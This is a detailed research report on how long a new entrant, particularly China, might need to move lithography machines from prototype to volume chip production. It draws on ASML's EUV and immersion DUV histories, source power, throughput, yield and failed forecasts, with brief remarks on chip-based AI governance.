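# How quickly a new entrant can move lithography from prototype to volume production

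## What separates a working prototype from volume production

Lithography is the chipmaking step in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Chip factories (fabs) repeat it dozens of times for each wafer, and how fine the pattern is largely determines how many transistors fit on a chip. The Dutch firm ASML makes nearly all of the advanced machines. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under pressure from the United States, has kept the most advanced type out of China, and China is trying to build its own.

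How long a newcomer would need to get from a working prototype to volume production of advanced chips depends heavily on which machine or result counts as the start. In extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced type in use, the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first images in the mid-1980s. ASML shipped prototypes in 2006 and a pre-production machine in 2010, and the first phones with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019, according to the company history *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022). EUV therefore took more than 30 years to reach phones counting from the first images, 13 years from the prototypes, and nine from the pre-production machine.

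Confusion also arises because sources define volume production differently. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that China had begun mass-producing immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type that still prints most layers of every advanced chip. "Mass" meant about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*; ASML shipped 131 in 2025. In September, the bank UBS estimated that China would reach high-volume production of such machines in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* points to the mid-2030s instead. Some of that gap is real disagreement,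 but some arises because UBS's estimate is for the output of machines, while the AI Futures Project's is for when chipmakers use them at scale to make a demanding class of chip.

### How a lithography machine prints a chip

A lithography machine is essentially a projector that shrinks its picture. The pattern for one layer of the chip is on a plate called the mask (or reticle). Before the wafer enters the machine, other equipment lays down a film of material and covers it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The machine shines light through the mask, and lenses shrink the image and focus it on the resist. Then the wafer moves slightly and the machine prints the next copy, until copies fill the wafer. Afterwards the fab bakes and develops the resist, etches away the material it no longer protects, strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. A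 wafer can spend up to six months in this cycle and pass through hundreds of steps, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025.

A short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, fixes how fine the pattern can be:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print. λ (lambda) is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the resist and the shape of the illumination. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k1, and *EUV Source for Lithography* (Fomenkov, 2018), a set of slides by an ASML engineer, gives typical values of 0.3 to 0.4.

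Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, so these machines keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Dividing 193 nm by 1.35 and multiplying by k1 gives the smallest feature, which is about 36 nm at the limiting k1 of 0.25 and 43 nm at a less demanding 0.3.

EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and most have a numerical aperture of 0.33, which limits their resolution to about 10 nm. ASML quotes 13 nm in practice, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.32. The same k1 gives the 8 nm that ASML quotes for the newer High-NA machines, which have an aperture of 0.55. The wavelength of EUV is about 14 times shorter than that of immersion DUV, but the aperture of most EUV machines is about four times smaller, so resolution improves by a factor of about 3.5.

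EUV machines are difficult to engineer. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into plasma hotter than the surface of the sun.

Fabs can get below 36 nm without EUV by multipatterning, which splits one layer into several exposures that each print part of the pattern, so that the finished lines lie closer together than a single exposure could put them. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began making 7 nm chips this way in 2018. ("7 nm" is a label for a generation, or node, of manufacturing and does not measure anything on the chip.) *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites an ASML estimate that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV. The extra steps require more masks and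 resist and create more chances of a defect. At the 295 wafers per hour of a good immersion machine, 34 passes take about seven minutes of machine time per wafer, not counting the etching in between. On a machine half as fast, they take fourteen.

### The ladder of milestones

Seven events lie between a new kind of light source and fabs full of machines, and announcements often run them together.

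| Milestone | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| First light | A source gives off light of the right wavelength | Whether it is bright and steady enough to run a machine |
| First printed pattern | The optics have left a legible pattern in resist | Whether one layer lines up with the next |
| First working chip | A circuit works, usually in a research laboratory | Speed, cost and the share of chips that work |
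| Pre-production machine | A chipmaker has a complete machine and develops a process on it | Whether the machine is productive enough for a factory |
| First chips sold | Customers buy products containing the chips | Whether the chipmaker can repeat this in quantity |
| Volume production | Chipmakers make chips for sale in quantity, at a yield that pays or that a state will fund | How many machines the toolmaker can supply |
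| Fleet | Dozens or hundreds of machines run in fabs | How far the leader has moved on meanwhile |

The earliest milestones attract the most publicity. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, draws a comparison with Esol, a South Korean firm that builds EUV sources for inspection equipment. Ahn said one could truthfully announce that Esol had developed an EUV source and printed a pattern, but the announcement would mean little for commercial chipmaking.

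The terms for the later stages are also ambiguous. "First light" can also describe a complete machine starting up in a customer's building, as it did for ASML's 2010 machine at Samsung, two years after a laboratory in Albany, New York had made test chips on a prototype. ASML described the prototypes as R&D tools (ASML, 2006). "Pre-commercial" is even less precise. The AI Futures Project points out that the term would fit ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019, so a forecast of "pre-commercial" Chinese machines by 2030 leaves up to 13 years of ambiguity.

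In the last stage of scaling up, the problem shifts from the machine to its suppliers. An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers. In 2022, with EUV already in volume production, ASML wanted to increase output from 40 machines a year to about 60, and Hofman reports that the main difficulty was getting suppliers to expand with it.

### Throughput, availability, overlay and yield

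Four quantities decide whether a machine climbs from the laboratory rungs to the factory ones.

Throughput is the number of wafers that the machine exposes per hour. In EUV it depends mostly on source power, the watts of EUV light that the source delivers to the rest of the machine, because the resist needs a fixed dose of energy before it will hold a pattern. Fomenkov records a test in which 246 watts gave 140 wafers per hour. By the same relation, a 15-watt source would allow about ten, even in a machine otherwise as good as ASML's. A current EUV machine costs about $180 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Spread over five years of round-the-clock operation, that price comes to about $33 for each pass of a wafer at 125 wafers per hour and about $410 at ten, and a 7 nm chip needs nine passes. In an interview published by the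 German laser maker TRUMPF, one of its partners on the light source called 125 wafers per hour "the magic number for cost efficiency in chip manufacturing".

Volume production requires high availability, the share of time in which a machine is able to work. An EUV source degrades as it runs, because the tin that makes the light also settles on the mirror that collects it, and the nozzle that fires the tin droplets has a limited life. In 2017 ASML reached 125 wafers per hour and, New Electronics reported, announced that it would next work on "the availability that is required for high-volume manufacturing". Availability of its newest model was 40% at the end of March 2018 and between 70% and 80% by November. Fomenkov's slides from that month list as an achievement a customer's average of more than 1,000 wafers a day over six weeks, whereas a machine running nonstop at 125 wafers per hour would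 process 3,000 a day. Even in mid-2021, two years after the first products went on sale, availability across the installed machines ranged from 75% to 95%, according to Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a summary of a conference talk by an ASML engineer.

Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with the one below. Overlay error on ASML's EUV models has fallen from 2.5 nm to 2.0 nm and then to about 0.9 nm, and a current immersion machine achieves 1.3 nm, the width of a few atoms. A contact that misses the wire beneath it ruins the chip, however sharp both patterns are. Multipatterning requires even tighter overlay, because lines in the same layer come from separate exposures, and any shift between exposures changes the gaps between neighbouring lines. An entrant that hopes to reach 7 nm with immersion DUV therefore needs excellent overlay as well as a good lens, and announcing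 that a machine has the right resolution does not show that its overlay is good enough.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, depends on the whole fab, but the lithography machine can lower it, for example through dust. A particle that lands on the mask is especially harmful because it is printed with every exposure, while one that lands on the wafer may ruin only a single chip. ASML's target for volume manufacturing was fewer than one new particle on the mask per 10,000 wafers exposed. A chipmaker with little experience may also struggle to tell whether poor yield comes from the machine, the etching or the resist.

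The number of working chips a lithography machine produces depends on its throughput multiplied by its availability and the fab's yield. A machine with half a rival's speed and half its availability, in a fab with half the yield, produces one eighth as many working chips, even though each shortfall might sound tolerable on its own.

### Why machines stall between rungs

A machine can print excellent patterns years before factories want it. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, says of the 2010 machine that the "basics were there" but that the company struggled to reach the productivity that would make EUV affordable. Improving one measure of performance also tends to worsen another. For instance, more source power requires faster tin droplets spaced further apart and better protection of the mirror, so higher throughput can reduce availability until engineers solve these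 problems.

Part of the delay comes from outside the machine. Chipmakers had to adapt masks, resists and design software to EUV, using results from each to adjust the others, and Benschop estimates that they needed one or two nodes to learn to use it fully. They also had an alternative in DUV, which engineers kept extending to finer features. VerWey writes that this success had made EUV research less urgent by the early 2000s.

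Some lithography technologies never got past the early stages of development. Around 2000 the industry was weighing several successors to DUV, and EUV had come fourth in a 1997 ranking by an American industry consortium. Nikon bet on electron-beam lithography but gave up in 2005, once it was clear that the method would never reach competitive throughput. According to VerWey, economics decided nearly all of these contests, and methods without throughput and reliability did not survive.

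Experience with one generation of lithography does not ensure that the next will reach volume production on schedule. ASML had already brought one generation of EUV to market when it forecast, in 2022, that High-NA machines would be in high-volume manufacturing in 2025. It shipped the first one in December 2023. By the end of 2025 customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on them, and ASML now expects volume use to begin in 2027. The delay is small compared with the first generation's, but it happened even though ASML was the world's only EUV maker and had the same suppliers and customers as before.

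A state-backed newcomer faces a looser commercial test. Chipmakers could justify buying the machine over a cheaper alternative once it reached 125 wafers per hour. A government that cannot buy the alternative may pay for a machine that processes only 40, and fabs may run it at a yield that would bankrupt a private firm. The newcomer could therefore take less time than ASML to get from its first pre-production machine to the first chips sold, but slow machines and poor yields would still limit output.

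### Chip-based governance and the two dates that matter

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and the AI Futures Project cites figures that put its share of the immersion DUV market at 98.7% in 2024. A few companies use these machines to make the specialised chips that advanced AI systems need in large numbers. Governments can therefore steer who builds or runs advanced AI by controlling, tracking or limiting AI chips and the machines that make them, an approach called chip-based governance. Examples include the ban on EUV sales to China and the export licences that the Netherlands has required for advanced immersion machines since 2023. The approach works only while few can make advanced chips, because a government can refuse licences only for chips and machines that its own firms or its allies' firms sell, and a rival that builds both at home doesn't need those licences.

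The AI Futures Project defines the two dates that matter here by what happens in fabs. The first is when Chinese immersion DUV machines able to make 7 nm chips enter large-scale commercial use. The second is when Chinese EUV machines able to make chips of 5 nm and below do so.

China already makes 7 nm chips on immersion machines bought from ASML. It cannot freely expand that production because more output needs more machines, and the Dutch government controls the supply. Reaching the DUV date would lift that limit on quantity, while reaching the EUV date would improve the chips themselves. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has tried to stretch multipatterning on its imported machines to 5 nm but has apparently not reached a viable yield. Between the two dates, China could add as much 7 nm capacity as it could build machines for, but it would pay for about 34 lithography steps where its competitors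 need nine.

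## ASML's record with EUV, from the 2006 prototype to volume

ASML has the only EUV programme that has gone from prototype to fleets of machines in fabs, so its history is the only direct evidence of how long that takes. It took 13 years from the first prototypes, far longer than the company and its backers had expected. The light source was the largest cause of the delay.

### From a consortium to the 100th machine

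In the mid-1990s the US Department of Energy stopped funding its national EUV programme, and the chipmaker Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997 Intel led the founding of EUV LLC, a consortium that committed $250 million to the department's laboratories, according to VerWey. ASML started its own EUV programme that year. It joined the consortium in 1999, over objections from some US officials, after promising to build an American factory and to buy 55% of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers. In 2001 it assigned a small group to build a prototype.

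The group finished in 2006, and that August ASML shipped two prototypes, one to the research institute imec in Belgium and one to a university laboratory in Albany, New York. imec did not complete its acceptance tests until the summer of 2008 (Derbyshire, 2008, *Slowly but surely, EUV moves toward reality*). ASML had planned to make the light from a xenon plasma, but xenon gave too little light, so the company changed to tin.

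The Albany machine printed the first full-field test chips (chips that fill the whole exposure area) in early 2008. ASML (2008) also reported that throughput had risen tenfold since installation, but the prototypes remained slow. Benschop's 2010 conference talk *EUV* gives their speed as four wafers per hour. It puts their combined output by early 2010 at a little over 3,000 wafers, which a machine running at 125 wafers per hour would process in about a day.

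About 1,000 people were working on the next model, the pre-production NXE:3100, as its first shipment, to Samsung, approached in 2010. In 2013 ASML shipped the NXE:3300, which it called a production system. The first products, Samsung's phones, followed six years later, in 2019. By then ASML had moved on to a later model, the NXE:3400, which chipmakers began ordering in batches in 2016, according to ASML's *History*, and which first shipped in 2017. ASML dates high-volume manufacturing to the start of 2020, the year TSMC began making 5 nm chips in volume. ASML shipped its 100th EUV machine that December.

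| Start of the count | Years to first products (2019) | Years to 5 nm chips and the 100th machine (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997: consortium forms and ASML starts its programme | 22 | 23 |
| 2006: prototypes ship | 13 | 14 |
| 2008: first full-field test chips | 11 | 12 |
| 2010: NXE:3100, the pre-production machine | 9 | 10 |
| 2013: NXE:3300 | 6 | 7 |
| 2017: NXE:3400B | 2 | 3 |

Counting to 2020 instead of 2019 adds one year to ASML's timeline, while counting from 2017 instead of 1997 removes 20. An accurate comparison with a newcomer therefore has to start from the same kind of machine. If the newcomer's chipmakers already have a complete machine for developing a process, the 2010 row is the closest match. A laboratory assembly that prints legible patterns is closer to the 2006 row or earlier.

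### Source power

ASML's engineers had expected the optics to be the hardest part. The German optics maker ZEISS solved that problem fairly early, Hofman writes, and attention moved to the light source. EUV mirrors reflect less than 70% of the light, which bounces about ten times between the source and the wafer, so only about 2% reaches the wafer. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* that processing 100 wafers per hour requires more than 200 watts from the source.

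ASML's supplier for the source was Cymer, a company in San Diego. Cymer's engineers had to redesign the laser several times, because each design reached a ceiling:

- In the sources that customers had by 2011, the tin droplet itself acted as one mirror of the laser, so the laser fired when a droplet arrived. The timing took care of itself, but engineers could not control the shape of the pulse. Only 0.8% of the laser energy became EUV light, and the sources delivered 10 W.
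- A new design started with a small, shaped laser pulse and amplified it. This gave 30 W in development work in 2011 and 2012, still with only about 1% conversion.
- Engineers then added a pre-pulse, a weaker laser pulse that spreads the droplet into a wider target just before the main pulse hits. Conversion rose to about 2.5%, and by 2013 development sources gave 50 W.
- The NXE:3300 sources had a fourth amplifier and used mirrors to focus the beam, because lenses had coped badly with the heat. They started at just over 40 W in mid-2014 and later reached 80 W and then 100 W.
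- To go beyond 100 W, Cymer built a stronger starting laser and more powerful amplifiers, which it demonstrated together in 2015.

In 2018, a 250 W source delivered 21.5 kilowatts of laser power to the droplets and converted 6% of it to EUV light, according to Fomenkov. In 2011, the figures were roughly 8 kilowatts and 0.8%. Laser power rose less than threefold while conversion rose more than sevenfold, so most of the gain in EUV power came from better control of the droplet and the pulse.

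The table follows power, speed and availability together. Dashes mark figures that the sources for that date do not give.

| Date | Source power | Wafers per hour | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | About 8 W | 4 | Prototypes at research institutes |
| 2011 | 10 W | – | NXE:3100 machines at customers |
| 2012 | 20 W | – | First-generation sources, 70% availability |
| April 2013 | 55 W | 43 | Equivalent speed for an NXE:3300 |
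| Mid-2014 | Over 40 W | – | First NXE:3300 machines in operation |
| July 2017 | 250 W | 125 | NXE:3400B at ASML's factory |
| 2018 | 250 W | – | Customers' machines, availability rising from 40% to 70–80% |
| July 2019 | – | Over 170 | NXE:3400C at ASML |
| 2021 | 250 W | – | Latest sources at customers, 92% availability |

The 2012 figures come from *Light sources for EUV lithography at the 22-nm node and beyond* (Fomenkov, Brown and colleagues, 2012), and the 2013 and 2019 figures come from ASML (2013) and ASML (2019). The last row comes from *Performance and availability of EUV Sources in high volume manufacturing* (Brandt, Graham and Fomenkov, 2021).

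Published accounts differ on when ASML reached 250 W, but the evidence favours 2017. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019) says Cymer first showed how to do it in 2014. Fomenkov dates 250 W on a prototype module to May 2017, 250 W together with 125 wafers per hour to July, and an industrialised version to December. ASML (2017) announced the 125 wafers per hour that July. In 2014, the first NXE:3300 light sources were running at little more than 40 W, and the abstract of *Laser produced plasma light source development for HVM* (2014) describes tests on development systems "targeted at the 250W configuration". The 2014 date probably refers to that target.

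Announced EUV source powers are measured under different conditions. ASML reported 100 W from a test source in 2008, but only in bursts, and customers' sources delivered 10 W three years later. In 2018 Fomenkov reported 450 W in bursts of 15 milliseconds, with the source on for 3% of the time. Factory throughput depends on the power a source can sustain while giving every exposure the same dose, so any newcomer's power figure should be checked against that standard.

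ASML ran a source at 250 W in May 2017, but customers did not have that power until 2018. Reliability then became the constraint. Fomenkov puts the life of the mirror that collects the EUV light at about 150 billion pulses, or 35 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses per second. The device that fires the tin droplets ran for a little over 700 hours on average, or about 29 days. Fabs therefore had to plan to replace or service major parts of the source after roughly every month of full use. ASML planned to reach 88% availability by the end of 2018. Brandt and colleagues report 92% for 2021, but only for the latest sources, and older machines did worse.

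### Masks, resist and the chipmakers' own work

Benschop's talk ranks the industry's critical issues with EUV for each year from 2005 to 2009. Resist came first in 2005, the light source from 2006 to 2008, and masks in 2009.

An EUV mask is a mirror made of molybdenum and silicon layers about 200 nm thick in total, with the circuit pattern in a light-absorbing material on top. Makers had to learn to produce these stacks without flaws and to find the flaws that remained. Dust was also a problem. The force holding a particle to the mask is proportional to the particle's radius, but the force of cleaning is proportional to the radius squared, so a particle half the size is twice as hard to remove. Chips with finer features are vulnerable to smaller particles. Wet cleaning also damaged the mask slightly each time.

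Older fabs protect their masks with a pellicle, a thin transparent film that keeps dust out of focus. EUV light has to cross the film twice, because the mask is a mirror, and the film absorbs some of it each time. By November 2018 ASML had a film that passed 83% of the light on each crossing, or about 69% over both. Fomenkov reports throughput of 140 wafers per hour without a pellicle, 116 with one, and a little over 100 with a second membrane added to filter out unwanted wavelengths. ASML also worked on keeping the machine clean enough to run without a pellicle, and by late 2018 it had roughly reached its target for new particles on the mask. It did not license its pellicle technology to Mitsui Chemicals for high-volume supply until July 2019, the same summer the first phones with EUV-made chips appeared.

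Resist also slowed the machine. A good resist has to produce fine patterns and smooth edges while needing little light, and improving one of these usually worsens another. Derbyshire reported in 2008 that the edges of 22 nm lines were rough by 5 to 6 nm, when production needed 2 nm. Part of the cause is that each EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon. The same dose therefore contains about a fourteenth as many photons, and random variation in where they land shows up in the pattern.

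A higher dose of light reduces the variation but takes longer to deliver. ASML needed more light for each wafer even as it raised the power of the source. It based the prototype's throughput figure on a dose of 5 millijoules per square centimetre, planned the NXE:3300 around 15, and tested the NXE:3400B at 20. At 20 millijoules, the prototype would have processed about one wafer per hour.

Chipmakers also had to develop their own processes, which required machines. Benschop's roadmap allowed one and a half to two years between a machine good enough for research and the start of production. Fomenkov and colleagues write that the NXE:3100 let chipmakers begin process development roughly five to seven years before production machines became available, but chipmakers had little capacity for this work. By January 2012 customers had run just over 5,300 wafers on the NXE:3100, according to ASML's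 results as published by Silicon Semiconductor. By November 2018 they had run more than 3.2 million on the later models.

A machine that was one year late could have its adoption delayed by several years, because chipmakers choose how to make each node well before production starts. Intel's 2003 roadmap showed EUV entering at the 32 nm node in 2009, and in 2008 an ASML vice president thought it would most likely enter at the 22 nm node. EUV entered production at 7 nm. Each time the machine was late, chipmakers built the node with DUV and multipatterning, and EUV had to wait for a later node.

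### What it cost, and who paid

VerWey writes that toolmakers quoted $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine in 2001 and that the price had risen to $120 million by 2010. Rising development costs drove out Nikon, ASML's last rival, in 2011. By 2012 ASML was short of cash, while its customers were evaluating the first machines.

ASML's three most important customers then paid for part of the work in exchange for shares. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. Less than the full $6 billion went into EUV, since some of it bought shares and the programme also supported machines for larger, 450 mm wafers. ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer in late 2012 and completed the purchase in 2013. Intel had already put $20 million into Cymer to keep it running during the industry's downturn in the early 2000s.

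ASML later did something similar with its optics supplier, ZEISS. In 2016 it agreed to buy 24.9% of ZEISS's semiconductor business for about €1 billion, and promised €220 million for research and €540 million in investment support, according to Laser Focus World. The money was mainly for the next generation of machines.

The timing suggests that the investment of 2012 and 2013 mattered. Source power at users' sites barely changed between the prototypes (8 W) and 2011 (10 W), then rose 25-fold by 2018. However, the pre-pulse, the idea that did most to raise conversion, predated the purchase. Fomenkov, Brown and colleagues reported nearly 50 W with a pre-pulse at Cymer's own site in 2012. The investment probably shortened the time from test stand to factory, but it's hard to tell by how much.

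### Forecasts and outcomes

Benschop once expected EUV to reach volume production in 2006. At a workshop in 2019, he admitted that he had been off by 13 years. Many other forecasts by well-informed people were also wrong.

| Forecast made | What the forecaster expected | What happened | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s, EUV LLC | A machine ready for fabs in 2004 | ASML shipped its first production model in 2013 | 9 |
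| 2003, Intel | EUV in use in 2009 | First products in 2019 | 10 |
| 2006, ASML | Pre-production machine "as early as 2009" | First shipped in 2010 | 1 |
| 2008, ASML | Mass production in 2012 at the earliest | First products in 2019 | 7 |
| 2009 and 2010, ASML | 125 wafers per hour in 2012 | Reached in July 2017 | 5 |
| January 2012, ASML | A proven 60 wafers per hour by the end of 2012 | Power equal to 43 wafers per hour in April 2013 | Missed |

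ASML (2006) made the third of these forecasts conditional on customers' commitment. Ron Kool, the company's vice president for EUV, made the 2008 forecast, and he was not strictly wrong because he gave only the earliest possible date. Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner (2009) and Benschop gave the same date for reaching 125 wafers per hour, a few months apart.

ASML was much better at predicting when it would ship a machine than when the machine would be productive. It delivered the NXE:3100 a year after its original target and the NXE:3300 in early 2013 against a plan of 2012, but its forecasts of throughput and volume production missed by five years or more. In three forecasts of EUV progress, the actual wait was 2.7 to 3.5 times the predicted one. Intel expected six years in 2003, and the industry needed 16. Kool's minimum was four years, and the actual figure was 11. Benschop's talk allowed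 two years to reach 125 wafers per hour, and ASML took seven. Three forecasts of one technology are too few for a general rule, but in these cases people close to the work still made large errors, all of them too optimistic.

### High-NA EUV, the second time round

High-NA EUV has also fallen behind schedule. ASML originally forecast volume production in 2025, but by January 2025 the date had slipped to 2026, according to van Gerven (2025) in *Shipment of ASML's high-NA tools to start "within a few months"*.

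In February 2026, ASML declared its next-generation EUV machines ready for production use. Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026) lists as evidence 500,000 wafers exposed, sufficiently precise patterns and about 80% availability, and gives a price of roughly $400 million per machine. Marco Pieters, ASML's chief technology officer, told Reuters that chipmakers had the knowledge to qualify the machines. Chipmakers would still need two to three years of testing and development to integrate them into manufacturing.

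In July 2026 ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* that Intel was using High-NA in volume manufacturing of some laptop processors, with yields matching those of ordinary EUV machines. Intel's first High-NA product came about two and a half years after the first High-NA shipment in December 2023, compared with nine years for the first generation of EUV.

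Intel, however, uses High-NA only for selected layers of its 18A node, and has qualified the same layers on ordinary EUV machines. 18A does not need High-NA, but Intel is using it to train its staff and refine its process before a later node, 14A, for which the machine will matter more (Cutress, 2026, *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*). ASML's plan for customers has three phases (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*). Chipmakers first do research on the machine, then run one or two layers to test it for volume manufacturing, and finally design their most critical layers around it. Intel's use in 2026 looks most like the second phase. Intel planned to begin risk production of 14A, the trial stage before volume, in 2027.

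Other chipmakers are waiting, mostly because of cost. Cutress cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a High-NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as an ordinary EUV exposure, and that High-NA will be cost-effective for most layers only from around 2030. TSMC has committed to little before 2030. Samsung plans to use High-NA for its 1 nm process, which it expects to mass-produce around 2030, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026).

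The machines have improved steadily in the meantime. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reported that availability reached 84% in July 2026, with a target of 90% for the fourth quarter. By mid-July customers had exposed more than 1.35 million wafers, most of them at Intel. The latest model processed 135 wafers per hour in acceptance tests. A report on Intel's acceptance of that model in December 2025 gave the requirement as 175, but TrendForce now gives 175 as the rate for a later version. The 135 and 175 figures may assume different doses or modes of operation.

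Like the first generation, High-NA requires changes outside the machine. Its optics halve the area one exposure can cover, from 858 to 429 square millimetres, so chipmakers have to print the largest chips in two halves and stitch them together. Larger masks would remove the need for stitching. TSMC and ASML are aiming for a pilot line for such masks by 2031 and full readiness by 2033, according to ASML (2026).

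### What one completed case can show

ASML took 13 years to go from an EUV prototype to volume production, but one success doesn't establish the minimum or typical time. An estimate based only on ASML also leaves out Nikon and Canon, which tried to develop EUV and gave up.

The record also doesn't show how much of the time the engineering required and how much ASML lost to other causes. The company put a small group on the prototype, funding was scarce in several of the following years, and chipmakers had a good alternative in DUV. This suggests that a more urgent programme could have gone faster. However, several steps in developing the light source depended on one another, and engineers found each new limit only after reaching the previous one.

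A newcomer can learn from published work which approach to EUV succeeded. ASML first made the light from xenon, and as late as 2010 three suppliers were still pursuing two rival ways of making it from tin. But the newcomer may have no equivalent of ZEISS, Cymer or TRUMPF, and no customers with the experience of Intel, Samsung and TSMC. ASML's record is a single case, so it can't show whether the published knowledge would make up for the lack of such partners.

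The NXE:3400B went from first shipment to products in about two years, but chipmakers had by then spent seven years learning on slower machines, and mask and resist makers had worked alongside them. A newcomer with an equally fast machine could not count on two years unless its chipmakers had done comparable work beforehand. Chinese fabs have years of experience with imported DUV machines, which would help with a domestic machine of that type, but they have never had an EUV machine from ASML to learn on.

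## Records of other lithography machines and other entrants

ASML needed 13 years to bring EUV from prototype to the first products. In the same decade, it took under three years to bring immersion DUV from prototype to a machine for volume production. The two projects shared an optics supplier and at least one major customer, so most of the gap comes from the technology. Immersion changed one part of a working machine, while EUV replaced nearly all of it. Other firms' records vary just as widely, and many end in a cancelled project.

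### Immersion DUV, the fast case

Around the year 2000, chipmakers expected their next machines to use 157 nm light instead of 193 nm light. The shorter wavelength required lenses made of calcium fluoride crystal, but tests on prototype machines showed that the crystal split the light in two, which blurred the image. The effect came from the material itself and far exceeded what the machine could tolerate, according to Hofman's *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* (2023).

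The solution was to keep the 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer. Numerical aperture equals the refractive index of the material in that gap multiplied by the sine of the steepest angle at which light arrives. At this wavelength, water has an index of about 1.44, compared with 1 for air. Microscope makers had used the technique for centuries, and IBM had described it for lithography in the 1980s. Researchers at MIT proposed pure water as the liquid in 2001, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. That December, Jan Mulkens, an ASML researcher, heard the idea discussed at a conference about 157 nm lithography and then formed a small team.

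| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2001 | Mulkens takes the idea back to ASML |
| Autumn 2003 | ASML shows images from a prototype, the AT:1150i |
| December 2003 | ASML announces a pre-production machine, the XT:1250i, with one order booked |
| Late 2004 | TSMC reports working 90 nm chips |
| First half of 2005 | ASML begins shipping the XT:1400i, with an aperture of 0.93 |
| Early 2006 | Shipments of the XT:1700i, the first model for volume production, are due to start |
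| 2007 | ASML ships the XT:1900i, with an aperture of 1.35, and chipmakers adopt immersion widely |

ASML (2003) promised the first XT:1250i for the third quarter of 2004, and Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML sells first immersion scanner* identifies TSMC as the buyer. *ASML Introduces the Industry's Highest NA Immersion Tool for Volume Chip Production* (2005) gives the date for the XT:1700i. At the end of 2005, ASML expected to ship 20 to 25 immersion machines in 2006. The path from conference to volume machine took a little over four years.

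ASML's newest dry machine, the TWINSCAN, already had most of what an immersion machine needed. Its two wafer stages let it measure one wafer while exposing another. ASML kept the measurement dry and used water only for exposure, so it did not have to learn to align wafers under a film of liquid. ZEISS slightly modified an ordinary lens, and the lasers, masks and resists did not change. Philips Research, a long-standing partner, had already built an immersion lens for optical discs, and its engineers helped design a system to hold and move water under the lens.

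ASML also took the risks one at a time. The XT:1250i had an aperture of 0.85, which a dry lens can reach, so it printed no finer lines than a dry machine. The water instead increased the depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. Chipmakers could get used to working with water before they had to depend on it for resolution. TSMC reported that yield and defect levels on its first immersion chips were comparable to those from dry machines, according to Design News' *Tomorrow's Lithography*. ASML did not go past an aperture of 1 until the XT:1700i, which it said improved resolution by 30%.

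Burn Lin, who ran lithography development at TSMC, wrote in a 2004 editorial that immersion had leapfrogged two "exotic technologies" but still had to run enormous numbers of wafers in production conditions to expose its problems. Bubbles under the lens spoiled the image, and droplets that escaped reacted with the resist. Slowing the wafer stage would have kept the water in place but made the machine too expensive to run. ASML's solution was the immersion hood, a ring around the last lens element, which over several years allowed it to triple wafer speed and cut defects by a factor of ten. In 2006 its XT:1700i processed a record 122 wafers per hour, while the EUV prototypes it shipped that year processed four.

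Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* explains the uneven pace of lithography by tracking the lens, light source, mask and resist alongside the machine. Immersion changed only the lens, and only a little, whereas EUV changed all four at once. A newcomer that already has a good dry DUV machine, and fabs that know how to use it, would be in roughly ASML's position in 2001. One that lacks either has to do that work first, and the AI Futures Project dates the industry's first DUV research machine to 1988, 15 years before ASML's immersion prototype.

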